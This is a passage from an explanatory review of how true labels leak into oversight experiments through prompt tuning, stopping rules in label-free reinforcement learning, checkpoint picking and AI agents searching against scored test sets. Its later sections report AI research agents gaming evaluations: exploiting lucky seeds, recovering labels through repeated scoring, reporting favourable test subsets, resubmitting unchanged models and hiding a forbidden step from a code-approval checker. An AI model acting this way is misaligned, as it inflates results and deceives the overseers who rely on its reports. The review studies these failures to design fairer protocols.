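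| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters, original prompt | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| 35 billion parameters, simpler prompt | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| 122 billion parameters, original prompt | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| 122 billion parameters, simpler prompt | 82.0 | 83.9 | about 1.9 |

Contrary to expectation, the change improved consultancy and barely affected debate. The original prompt had made debate look better by making consultancy perform worse. A team that tried both prompts and published only the results from the original would have reported nearly twice the advantage for debate, and readers would have had no way to tell.

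Elasky and colleagues report both figures and treat 7.3 points as the more robust estimate. They could notice bad arithmetic without an answer key, but they needed one to compare the prompts' scores, and they made that comparison on the same 976 problems that supplied the main result. They had therefore already used those problems' labels when they settled on the lower figure. The revision seems unlikely to have made the method look better than it is, since it weakened their headline claim. They didn't repeat the check on two other pairs of models, where debate led by 14.0 and 15.7 points on visual puzzles.

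*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) compared debate with consultancy on 100 school mathematics questions, using a judge with only "basic prompting". This leaves little room for labels to influence the prompt's wording, but even an untuned prompt may still suit one method better than the other.

Elasky and colleagues also propose a test for deciding in advance whether debate will help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Measuring the first condition requires true labels, so an overseer who lacks them could run the test only on a similar task with known answers and hope that the result carries over.

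### Is a frozen prompt ordinary engineering knowledge?

One defence of prompt revision is that many of its lessons apply to other tasks. A researcher learns on one task that judges should ignore unverified quotations, or that a model does better when told to work step by step, and uses the same instruction on the next task. This is legitimate if the researcher freezes the instruction before applying it to the target task, because people without answers to the target task could do the same. Bowman and colleagues planned to let participants in later experiments practise on a different task from the one being measured. Perez and colleagues treat learning from other labelled tasks as a legitimate setting of its own, but object to comparing its results with those of methods that had no such help.

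The defence doesn't justify a prompt that someone revised on the same benchmark used to score it, even if the wording sounds general. For instance, Elasky and colleagues' original prompt instructed the judge to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Whatever its origin, this instruction can give the judge a rough idea of how many answers are right. It helps on a benchmark where the stronger model solves about 74% of the problems by itself, but if that model solved only 20%, the same instruction would encourage the judge to accept wrong solutions.

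General instructions also carry over less reliably than the defence suggests. Khan and colleagues found that some prompt changes helped one family of models but not another, so they revised their prompts on both at once. According to *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, the best order for the examples in a few-shot prompt often fails to transfer between models. In a fair test, a frozen prompt that transfers badly will get a lower score, and an overseer would need to know that.

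A prompt may reflect label information even if the team using it never revised it. If the prompt comes from an earlier paper on the same benchmark, its developers may have tuned it on that benchmark's labels, in which case the new team benefits from labels it never looked at. Perez and colleagues therefore advise researchers not to reuse settings that earlier work tuned on the same benchmark, and to choose them again using only the few examples the method is supposed to have.

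## When should label-free reinforcement learning stop, and who decides?

A researcher can freeze a prompt before starting on the target task, but training changes the model at every step, and someone has to choose which version to keep. In *label-free reinforcement learning*, the rewards come from the model's own outputs. In many such runs, accuracy rises at first and later collapses, sometimes to zero, so the published result depends heavily on when training stopped.

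Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the method in the opening example, rewards a solution when its final answer matches the most common answer among the model's own samples. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* compares it with Intuitor, which rewards confidence. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a solution, Intuitor compares the model's prediction with a uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability:

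Reward = average over tokens of KL(uniform distribution ‖ model's prediction)

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the model concentrates its prediction on fewer tokens. With only two possible tokens, a 50/50 prediction would score 0 and a 90/10 prediction would score 0.51, whichever token was right.

### How a wrong majority strengthens itself

Suppose a model solves a problem eight times. Five solutions end in 12 and three end in 15, the right answer. TTRL gives the first five a reward of 1 and the others 0. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward (0.625) from each reward and divides by the standard deviation (0.48). Each solution ending in 12 gets a score of +0.77, and each one ending in 15 gets −1.29. The update makes solutions with positive scores more likely and the rest less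 likely, so the model moves away from the right answer.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where repeated updates lead. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally compares answers with an answer key.) Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and β the strength of a penalty for changing the model. If training continued with the same rewards until the model settled, p would become

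New p = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, one such round raises the probability of a wrong answer from 60% to 80%, and a second raises it to 92%. A right answer that starts at 30% falls to 15% and then 6%. A real update changes the probabilities less, but it still makes the wrong answer more likely to win the next vote and be rewarded again. He et al. prove that p approaches 1 if the majority answer never changes.

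The same process raises accuracy when the majority is right, which explains why training can help without adding any knowledge. He et al. also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using a confidence reward. Training changed whether the model's preferred answer was right in only three cases. In the other 22, the model just became more confident.

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong majority answers cause the later collapse. When they used true answers to exclude the wrong majority answers from training, accuracy stayed stable. Without this filter, the majority answers became less and less accurate, and the model's performance then dropped sharply.

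### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority-vote rewards and once with true labels. Early in training, majority voting matched or beat the true labels on three sets of competition problems. After that, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied four settings across five label-free rewards, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings they found, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

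The rewards failed in different ways. One was the probability of the whole solution. This is a product of token probabilities, so it shrinks with every extra token, and the model learned to write very short solutions. Rewards based on average uncertainty led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Majority voting and Intuitor's reward degraded more slowly.

Results also depend on the starting model. In *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, TTRL raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 58% to about 74%, but reduced a 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 23.4% to zero. The smaller model often produced no correct solution to a problem, so any majority answer to that problem was wrong.

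Collapse also depends on the number of training problems. In runs of 600 steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 128 problems or fewer, but always saw it with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this as a race between the model settling on an answer to each problem and a shared bias growing across all of them. Some parameters mainly affect one problem, while others push the answers to all problems in the same direction. With N problems, each problem's own parameters get 1/N of the training signal, but the shared parameters get all of it. With ten times as many problems, each answer takes ten times as long to settle, which gives a small shared bias ten times as long to grow.

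Ding simulated this with problems with two possible answers, where the initial majority was right 80% of the time. In one setting, the threshold was about 536 problems. Accuracy stayed near 80% below the threshold, but above it every problem ended up with the same answer, so accuracy fell to 50% while the majority-vote reward reached 0.999.

### Peak and final scores

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, give figures that show how much the stopping point can matter. Their method, OM-GRPO, rewards a solution according to how many of the other samples share its answer, but leaves the answer's own tokens out of the update. The model can then raise its reward only by changing its reasoning. They compared it with several baselines on a validation set of 5,000 mathematics problems:

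| Model size and source of reward | Start | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, separate reward model | 53.1% | 55.2% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, OM-GRPO | 53.0% | 64.4% | 63.7% |
| 14 billion parameters, majority vote | 76.3% | 79.8% | 75.1% |
| 14 billion parameters, OM-GRPO | 76.4% | 80.6% | 80.3% |

The baseline in the first row gets its rewards from a second model that scores the steps of each solution, rather than from majority voting. It peaked at step 20 and reached zero at around step 40. The method would appear to help slightly if only the peak were reported, but to ruin the model if only the final result were. OM-GRPO looks much the same whether its peak or its final result is reported.

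The third row matters more for TTRL because both use a majority-vote reward. Majority voting was 3.5 points above its starting score at its peak but 1.2 below it by the end. OM-GRPO leads majority voting by 0.8 points if both teams can find their best checkpoint, and by 5.2 if both keep the last one.

The final score isn't a neutral measure either, since it depends on how long the run lasted. A team that had decided in advance to stop the first baseline at step 20 would have got 55.2% without using any labels, but one that had decided on step 40 would have got nothing useful. Neither team would have had an obvious reason to prefer its stopping point.

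Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, tested five rewards that penalise uncertainty, length or both. The most successful in their main experiments was the negative of the solution's length, as a fraction of the maximum allowed. Every method eventually collapsed, so they halted each run that had improved on the starting model "at its peak validation accuracy" and evaluated that checkpoint.

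This stopping rule uses true labels. Zhang and colleagues describe collapsed runs as falling to 0% accuracy, whereas agreement with the model's own majority normally rises during a collapse, so "accuracy" can't mean self-agreement here. They don't name the validation set when they describe the rule, but they write in an appendix that they tracked the models on it every five steps, and in a caption to the resulting plots they name AIME 24, a set of 30 competition problems. AIME 24 is also one of the six benchmarks in their results. If it was the validation set, the AIME 24 scores include some luck from selection, unlike the scores on the other five.

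With an 8-billion-parameter model, the length penalty raised average accuracy from 41.0% to 63.1%, slightly above the 62.6% from training on true labels. The gain is too large to be luck, but the half-point lead is weak evidence that the penalty works better than true labels. In the appendix, Zhang and colleagues define the end of training as the peak for unsupervised runs and the start of the plateau for supervised ones. If the reported scores follow the same definition, the stopping rule favoured the unsupervised runs.

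This kind of reporting can hide a rapid fall in accuracy. A weaker model began at 43.9%, and its reported averages with four of the rewards were between 44.0% and 44.7%. Zhang and colleagues mark these runs as "semi-collapse" because accuracy rose only briefly before falling rapidly. Without the footnote, the scores would look like four small improvements. Zhang and colleagues mark runs that declined from the start as collapsed and give no scores for them, so no reported checkpoint can be worse than the starting model on the validation set.

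Ye and colleagues report the best validation checkpoint for baselines that collapse late in training. This helps the baselines, as the choice of layer and direction helped CCS in the ICM experiments, so it makes OM-GRPO's advantage more convincing. It also means their main results overstate what someone without an answer key could expect from majority voting. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* evidently didn't report the peak for its smallest model, since it gives a score of zero and even the untrained version scored 23.4%.

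A label budget can omit the labels used to decide when to stop training. Wang and colleagues propose obtaining true answers for a fraction of the training problems, 20% in their experiments, and using the model's majority answer for many of the others. Their stated goal is to maximise the performance of the *best* checkpoint within this budget, but the budget doesn't include the additional labels needed to identify that checkpoint. The true answers obtained for training would be a poor substitute, because the method selects problems where it predicts the majority answer is wrong.

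### Can a team see the collapse coming without answers?

The reward is a poor guide to when training should stop, because it rises both when accuracy improves and when accuracy collapses. In one majority-vote run, Ye and colleagues found that the reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model answered "1" to almost every problem.

Checking agreement on held-out problems doesn't solve this, because the majority answers change along with the model. In weak-to-strong training, stopping on weak labels can help partly because the supervisor stays the same. A team could save the starting model's majority answers and compare later checkpoints with those, but that would favour checkpoints that repeat the starting model's mistakes, much like the imitator in the weak-to-strong example.

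The variety of answers across *different* problems is more useful. Unrelated problems shouldn't all have the answer 1, so if a model gives that answer to all of them, a team can spot the failure without an answer key. Under majority voting, Ye and colleagues saw the number of different answers fall steadily towards one. With OM-GRPO, it stayed close to the level seen in training on true labels. They used this measure to explain the collapse, not to decide when to stop. A stopping rule would need a threshold, which a team could set on another task with known answers and then freeze. The rule might still miss a milder decline, such as the 14-billion-parameter model's.

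Answers can also stay varied while accuracy collapses. Ding trained a small network to compare two sums and added a reward for using both answers equally often. This stopped the network from always giving the same answer, but its accuracy still fell to chance. It had become confident in an arbitrary rule that happened to divide the problems evenly, so a team monitoring only the balance of answers would have missed the failure.

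Measures of the model's internal uncertainty have a different weakness. They move in different directions for different methods, so an alarm designed for one method's failure could miss another's. In longer runs by Ye and colleagues, a confidence reward drove uncertainty almost to zero and moved the model far from its starting point. A method that compares the model's answers across rewordings of a question drifted towards high uncertainty instead. Majority voting collapsed while the model's overall predictions stayed close to their starting point, because most of the change was in the few answer tokens.

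Some promising warning signs of collapse need true labels. One is the falling accuracy of the majority answers, which Wang and colleagues observed before the collapse. Another is the "Model Collapse Step" of He and colleagues, the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training on true labels, so He and colleagues recommend the measure as an efficient way to choose a model to train. They say it needs no true labels, but they define reward accuracy as whether the model's own reward matches the reward based on the true answer, so using the measure as defined would bring true labels into the choice of model.

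An early warning can be wrong even when it is based on true labels. In another experiment, He and colleagues had models mark their own solutions to arithmetic puzzles. Reward accuracy dropped at around step 200, as the models began to exploit their own marking, then recovered while true performance kept improving. A team that stopped at the first drop would have lost most of the benefit. On these puzzles, at least, the team could legitimately watch true performance, because a simple program can check whether an expression reaches its target number.

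Ding tried to predict collapse before training began. The predictor measures how strongly an update on one problem affects the others in the untrained network, then runs a simplified simulation 24 times to estimate the probability of collapse. It ranked risk well, rating a case that collapsed as riskier than one that didn't about 87% of the time. But its probabilities were badly calibrated and, on average, much too low. With a 50% cutoff, it classified 71% of cases correctly, no better than always predicting collapse. In one setting, a measure of the network's initial vulnerability was zero to three decimal places, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

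One reason is that the connections between problems change during training, though Ding found that this didn't explain all the errors. The predictor could help a team decide which of two planned runs is riskier, but a low estimate doesn't guarantee that a run is safe. It predicts only whether a run will collapse, so it doesn't identify the best checkpoint. Ding tested it on small networks, not on pretrained language models.

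### Training on the test questions

TTRL often trains on the same questions that researchers later use to measure accuracy. This can be legitimate because training uses only the questions, though it would be a serious error in ordinary machine learning. Someone who wants answers to 40 hard problems has those problems and can train on them. Researchers should declare this overlap, since the resulting score describes performance on questions the model was trained on.

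This setting may also make stopping easier, because test sets are often small. When He and colleagues trained their 1.7-billion-parameter model on 40 competition questions, accuracy rose and then levelled off, and the model also improved on a separate set of problems. Training on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong also led to gains on other problems. They attribute this to training on so few problems changing the model only locally. If accuracy stays level, a team can keep the last checkpoint and lose little. However, He and colleagues found the safe range of up to 128 problems by measuring true accuracy with one model, and it may not hold for others.

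A model can get worse in other ways while its accuracy holds steady. Ye and colleagues used majority voting to train a 3-billion-parameter model on the questions from five mathematics benchmarks. They report that its average score fell from 36.9% to 35.1%, and interpret this as the model converging on wrong answers. That average combines two measures that moved in opposite directions. The accuracy of a single answer rose from 27.6% to 33.2%, while the chance that at least one of several answers was right fell from 46.3% to 37.0%. Whether training should have stopped earlier therefore depends partly on whether the model will be used to give one answer or several.

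Whatever the purpose, having the questions doesn't justify using their answers to choose a checkpoint. A team that trains on 40 questions and reports whichever checkpoint scores best against the answer key is in the same position as the team in the opening example. Luck also affects the score more with so few questions, because each one is worth 2.5 points.

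## What happens when AI agents search against a labelled score?

An AI agent that runs its own experiments can try hundreds of training methods in a few days, and it can use every score it receives from a labelled test set to decide what to try next. The best-known example is Anthropic's April 2026 study *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the weak-to-strong problem and asked them to raise PGR.

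In the main task, a model predicts which of two chatbot responses people prefer. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents worked a combined 800 hours over five days, cost about $18,000, and reached a PGR of 0.97. By this measure, the student did almost as well as if it had trained on true labels.

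### How labels reached the agents

Wen, Qiu and colleagues removed all labels from the agents' workspaces. To test a method, an agent sent its predictions for the test questions to a server, which returned a PGR. Agents could do this as often as they liked, and they adaptively reused the test set faster than any human team could. The researchers therefore acknowledge that "essentially our test set is a validation set".

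The methods that came out of the search can still look label-free. One that scored 0.93 trains a CCS probe on the student's activations. It picks the layer with the lowest training loss and the sign that agrees with most of the weak labels, whereas these two choices often depend on true labels. It then adjusts the student to answer confidently and consistently when the two responses swap places, and combines the predictions of 16 training runs. Someone without true labels could carry out every step, but could not have known that this was one of the best methods the agents had tried. Four others that Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in detail sound just as reasonable but scored between 0.62 and 0.78.

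Selection adds more when the candidates differ more, and the agents' instructions encouraged variety. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas. According to Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), they reached almost triple the human figure, or a little below 0.69. Both teams of agents received scores, so the comparison doesn't show what either would have achieved without scores.

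Some agents also exploited luck. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated this. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the test has 2,000 questions, the models are 80% accurate, and the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points. If 20 seeds are equally good and their errors are independent, the best will score 1.7 points above average by chance, which adds 0.08 to PGR. Further rounds could add more, because a model trained to imitate the lucky one will probably repeat some of its lucky answers on the same test questions.

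Repeated scoring also lets agents recover some of the test labels. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified entries that relied on hacks. This statement follows two examples from mathematics and coding, so it may not cover milder seed picking on the chat task.

Other automated research has had similar problems. In a pilot for *Automating ML for Science* (2026), an agent tried to improve published results on 12 scientific tasks, using the original code and data. It severely gamed the evaluation on five of them. In some cases it reported results on a favourable part of the test set, or used test data to choose models or hyperparameters. The paper points out that such gaming need not be deliberate, because scientific code often lacks fixed data splits or a clear definition of the score.

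### Why submission limits did little

Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed the hacks only when the limit was very tight, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. At any limit they considered practical, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared.

One likely reason is that each score can reveal a lot about the labels. A score on 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry up to about 10 bits of information. A hundred submissions could in principle carry 1,000 bits, enough to specify 1,000 yes/no labels. Real scores reveal much less because they tend to fall in a narrow range, but choosing a good method doesn't take many bits. Agents can also use weak labels or unlabelled data to discard poor ideas, and save their submissions for close decisions.

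Less detailed feedback may not reduce the benefit either. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop models for eight ordinary machine learning tasks. Agents that learned only whether each new model beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full validation scores. With 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of this limited feedback, so the agent receives at most about 24 bits of information. With 5,000 validation examples, that limit guarantees, at 95% confidence, that the best model's validation score is within 4.7 points of its true accuracy.

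The guarantee limits score inflation but not hidden supervision. The agents evidently found good models using those few bits of information from the labels, which a supervisor without labels could not have provided.

### Shortcuts that survived a change of data

Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to detect overfitting by including *out-of-distribution* questions, which come from a different source or difficulty level than the training questions. They added AIME competition problems for mathematics, where the model judges whether a solution is correct, and harder problems for coding. But some methods that exploited patterns in the datasets also scored well on these questions.

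On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and used that answer instead of the supervisor's labels. The pattern evidently also held for competition problems. On the coding task, agents grouped the solutions by which language model seemed to have written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. The groups would still help predict correctness on harder problems if the same models wrote those solutions. Agents also wrote and ran tests on the code, a method that can work at any difficulty. An out-of-distribution test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working on the new data, and these shortcuts still worked on harder questions.

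The out-of-distribution questions were also part of the test set the agents searched against. If a shortcut failed on those questions at first, the agents could have adjusted it until it worked.

Some of these shortcuts do not depend on true labels. A team can find the most common answer without an answer key, as in test-time reinforcement learning. Wen, Qiu and colleagues treat this shortcut as a hack because it bypasses the weak supervisor, so a high PGR no longer measures how well a fallible supervisor can teach. Labels matter when an agent uses scores to learn that the most common answer is usually right, or to learn which group of solutions to trust.

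Because of these shortcuts, the researchers ran the main search only on the chat task, which was harder to hack. They kept mathematics and coding to test whether the resulting methods would work elsewhere.

### What does a PGR of 0.97 mean?

Anthropic reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Its coding score was still about twice that of the best method tuned by people. A second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. The researchers didn't add or remove components for these tests, but allowed hyperparameter tuning. If they tuned by PGR on the new tasks, the transfer scores benefited from true labels too.

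These results make it unlikely that the 0.97 was mostly luck with the chat questions, since lucky answers to those questions would not help on mathematics. Work by Bertran and colleagues supports this conclusion. After an ordinary search, they summarised an agent's method in 32 tokens. A new agent with this summary and labelled training data, but no validation set, could largely reproduce the result. They found serious overfitting when they gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the held-out result, but this advantage disappeared when a new agent worked from a short summary.

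The April agents fall somewhere between these cases. They had no direct access to the labels, but they had unlimited scores and sometimes tried to exploit them, so their 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. Measuring the inflation would require testing on new chat questions that no agent had submitted answers to. The rest of the 0.97 would be real performance, but the agents still relied on true labels, through the scores, to find their method.

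Final selection alone can matter a good deal in automated research. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions for AI agents. Choosing each agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of entries winning medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that increase is luck, because the same test scores decided the medals. The April agents could use test scores throughout the search as well as at the end.

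The transfer results also suggest that the methods depended on the particular tasks and models. The second method relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker on coding than on mathematics. A supervisor without labels who didn't know this before using the method might make the student worse without noticing.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration improved the held-out result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic says this was the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also says it was the winning method. The technical report identifies it as a different method, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so the trial doesn't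 show whether the method that scored 0.97 would work in production.

The method in the trial asks the untrained student which response it prefers, and uses the strength of that preference to correct the supervisor's labels. On the production data, the preferences were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect they failed to elicit what the student knew. They asked only for a single-token answer, A or B, and did not let the student reason before choosing.

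This explanation is plausible, but it overlaps with the idea that the method was too closely fitted to the original data and models. Better questioning could help separate the two. If it produced strong, accurate preferences and the gain returned, the elicitation step was the problem. If the gain didn't return even with such preferences, the method probably depended on something else about the original setting. A team could measure the strength of the preferences without labels, but would need labels to measure their accuracy.

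### A hidden benchmark and a separate audit

A follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), kept more of the evaluation out of the agents' reach. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. They designed training methods for a small model, trained it for about 30 minutes per method, and submitted the trained model instead of a list of predictions.

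A separate program tested each model on three to five public benchmarks and returned the scores. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these figures, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour.

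Each behaviour also had a hidden benchmark, and file permissions kept the agents from reading its data. The method at the top of the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten behaviours. To choose a method for further tests, the researchers picked whichever of the leading methods did best on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the benchmark a validation set for that choice. For the final test they used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour and another judges the conversation. The chosen methods beat the untrained models in almost every comparison.

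The researchers also acknowledge that the agents' best benchmark scores are somewhat too high, because each is the maximum of roughly 150 noisy measurements. They therefore don't treat their comparison with 28 human researchers as a direct contest. The humans had up to eight hours to propose a method and couldn't revise it after seeing a score.

A hidden benchmark can fail to reveal that a method works only narrowly. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports an experiment in which agents tried to stop a model from obeying instructions planted in the text it was processing. The agents received scores from only one benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and on a third it did worse than the untrained model. It still closed 69.4% on the benchmark that the main study had kept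 hidden, and that result alone would have suggested that the method worked broadly.

Methods with higher scores also did not always do better in the audit. Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different parts of the leaderboard for each of two behaviours. On Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. For planted instructions, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The later part of the search may have fitted the benchmarks without making the models much safer. But the small models may also have been close to the best they could do, and four methods per behaviour are too few to tell.

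### What counted as cheating

One AI model read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning, and another reviewed the suspicious ones. They identified 39 attempts (2.4%) as cheating, and the researchers excluded them. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to hide a forbidden step from the program that approved their code. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most cheating, because these agents' attempts to cheat still tend to show in their reasoning.

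The 2.4% is the share of attempts that broke the rules. It doesn't measure how much the labels contributed, because the other 1,562 attempts also received scores that could guide the search. That guidance matters less here than in April's weak-to-strong study, which was meant to represent supervisors who have no reliable answers. Developers who want to reduce deception already have benchmarks for it and can legitimately search against them.

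In later experiments, Chen and colleagues used scores from Petri itself to guide the search. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the search used Petri scores, the 65% is a validation score and may be somewhat inflated.

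In a similar week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.0, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The winner scored 21.6 and only just met the limit on refusals. A search that rewards safety scores will tend to push refusals up to the limit researchers set, so barely meeting that limit is weak evidence that the model has not become less helpful.

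## Which protocols keep the labels out, and when is using them fair?

Researchers need true labels to measure the final result of an oversight experiment, and they can also have good reasons to use them earlier. A team with a new idea may first want to know whether any version of it works, and picking the best of twenty checkpoints by true accuracy is a quick way to find out. If even that checkpoint fails to beat its supervisor, the team can drop the idea without looking for a label-free selection rule. A real overseer will also have some labels, such as answers to easier questions or to older ones that people have since settled.

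### A rule for fair choices

Mucsányi and colleagues define a *setting* as the resources available during development, including data, labels, tools and the engineers' knowledge, together with the environment in which the finished model will work. They advise researchers to compare methods by these resources and environments rather than by the name of the setting, since a paper may claim not to use some kind of label and still use an equivalent.

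A published score is a forecast of what the intended user would get from the method. If the researchers relied on information the user lacks, the score describes a procedure the user can't carry out. A choice is therefore fair if the intended user could make it with the information the experiment allows them. This extends the earlier test of whether the choice could have been made if nobody had the answers.

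To apply the rule, researchers have to state who the user is and what that user knows. Choosing a checkpoint with 25 labelled scans is fair in an experiment about hospitals that can label 25 scans, but unfair in one about overseers who can't label any. Using true labels for the final score is fair as long as nothing else depends on that score.

Oracle results are also fair if the researchers present them as an answer to a different question: how good is the best model this method can produce?

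### A protocol in five steps

The steps below apply the rule to an experiment whose user has no true labels for the target task. The four routes by which labels can enter are tuning, stopping, picking and prompt revision.

| Step | Routes it closes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the label budget | None, but it exposes all four | Record-keeping |
| 2. Develop on some tasks, then freeze everything | Tuning and prompt revision | Frozen settings may suit the final tasks badly |
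| 3. Name the selection rule and stopping step in advance | Stopping and picking | The chosen checkpoint is usually not the best one |
| 4. Run once on untouched tasks and model sizes | All four, for choices made after seeing final scores | A single noisy result, with little chance to repair mistakes |
| 5. Log every evaluation against true labels | None, but it lets others check the first four steps | Slower work, because someone must control access to the labels |

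A *label budget* lists all the true labels that researchers consult at any stage of a project, why they consult them, and how many times. For example, it might record that eight development tasks had 500 labels each, consulted about 300 times for tuning and prompts, and that four final tasks had 1,000 labels each, consulted once. The count matters because the same 500 labels can guide far more choices when consulted 300 times than when consulted once. The budget should also include labels used to build the dataset, for instance to balance the classes.

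Freezing applies to the prompts, hyperparameters, answer-extraction code and choice of method. Burns and colleagues did much of this when they held out half of their language tasks. If a frozen learning rate suits the final tasks poorly, the score will drop, but the intended user would have suffered the same loss.

The selection rule can include conditions if they can be checked without labels. A team using majority-vote rewards might write: "Keep the checkpoint from step 400. If the number of different answers to the 500 problems falls below 50 before then, keep the last checkpoint before the drop." *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) allows staged designs like this if researchers write down the decision rules first. *Preregistration* means publicly recording a plan before collecting the data. Vaccaro's template is for studies of how language models behave, which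 need one because different versions of the same experiment can give opposite results. Across 2,430 simulated versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it, the results ranged from a strong effect to a strong reverse effect.

A team could try many prompts and models first and preregister only what worked, so Vaccaro's template requires researchers to disclose how many of each they tried beforehand. Dishonest teams can still lie, but a public record makes lying riskier.

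*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) splits pre-registration into two parts. Researchers define the problem and the test data before training. Just before testing, they record the details of the finished model and any earlier access to the test data. Between the two, they train and validate as usual. In an oversight experiment, any true labels they use for validation should come from the development tasks.

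### Running once

The strictest way to keep labels from influencing the choice of model is to commit to one that hasn't been released yet. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers register their prompts, settings and analysis, then run them on the first eligible model released afterwards. They tested this on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, language models estimated how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. Prompts or settings that produced a false effect with one model failed to do so with the next about 73% of the time. In a preregistered test on a newly released model, six of seven such effects disappeared.

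However, testing on a new model does not replace testing on new tasks, because an instruction that a team learned from the target labels, like the earlier one about sarcasm, will probably help the next model too. About a quarter of the false effects also carried over.

Running only once is risky because a server may crash or a script may contain a bug, so the plan should cover such cases. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) preregistered a rule that any recorded deviation would make all its claims "descriptive only". It recorded one deviation and so gave no verdicts on its hypotheses. A milder rule would allow a rerun if the team finds the fault before seeing any scores.

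Software can do much of the logging. If the labels sit on a server that returns only scores, as in the August 2026 study of AI agents, the server can record every request. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026), a companion to Roth's study of leakage, describes software that allows repeated validation but rejects a second final assessment. No one has tested whether it reduces errors in practice. Automatic checks can also fail without anyone noticing. In *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), researchers report that they built a tool to enforce their plan but never connected it. When they examined the tool, it detected no quantitative claims in their manuscript.

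Logs also don't record what happens when a researcher reads labelled examples and then rewrites a prompt. Someone outside the team can prevent this by holding the labels for the final tasks.

### What existing checklists cover

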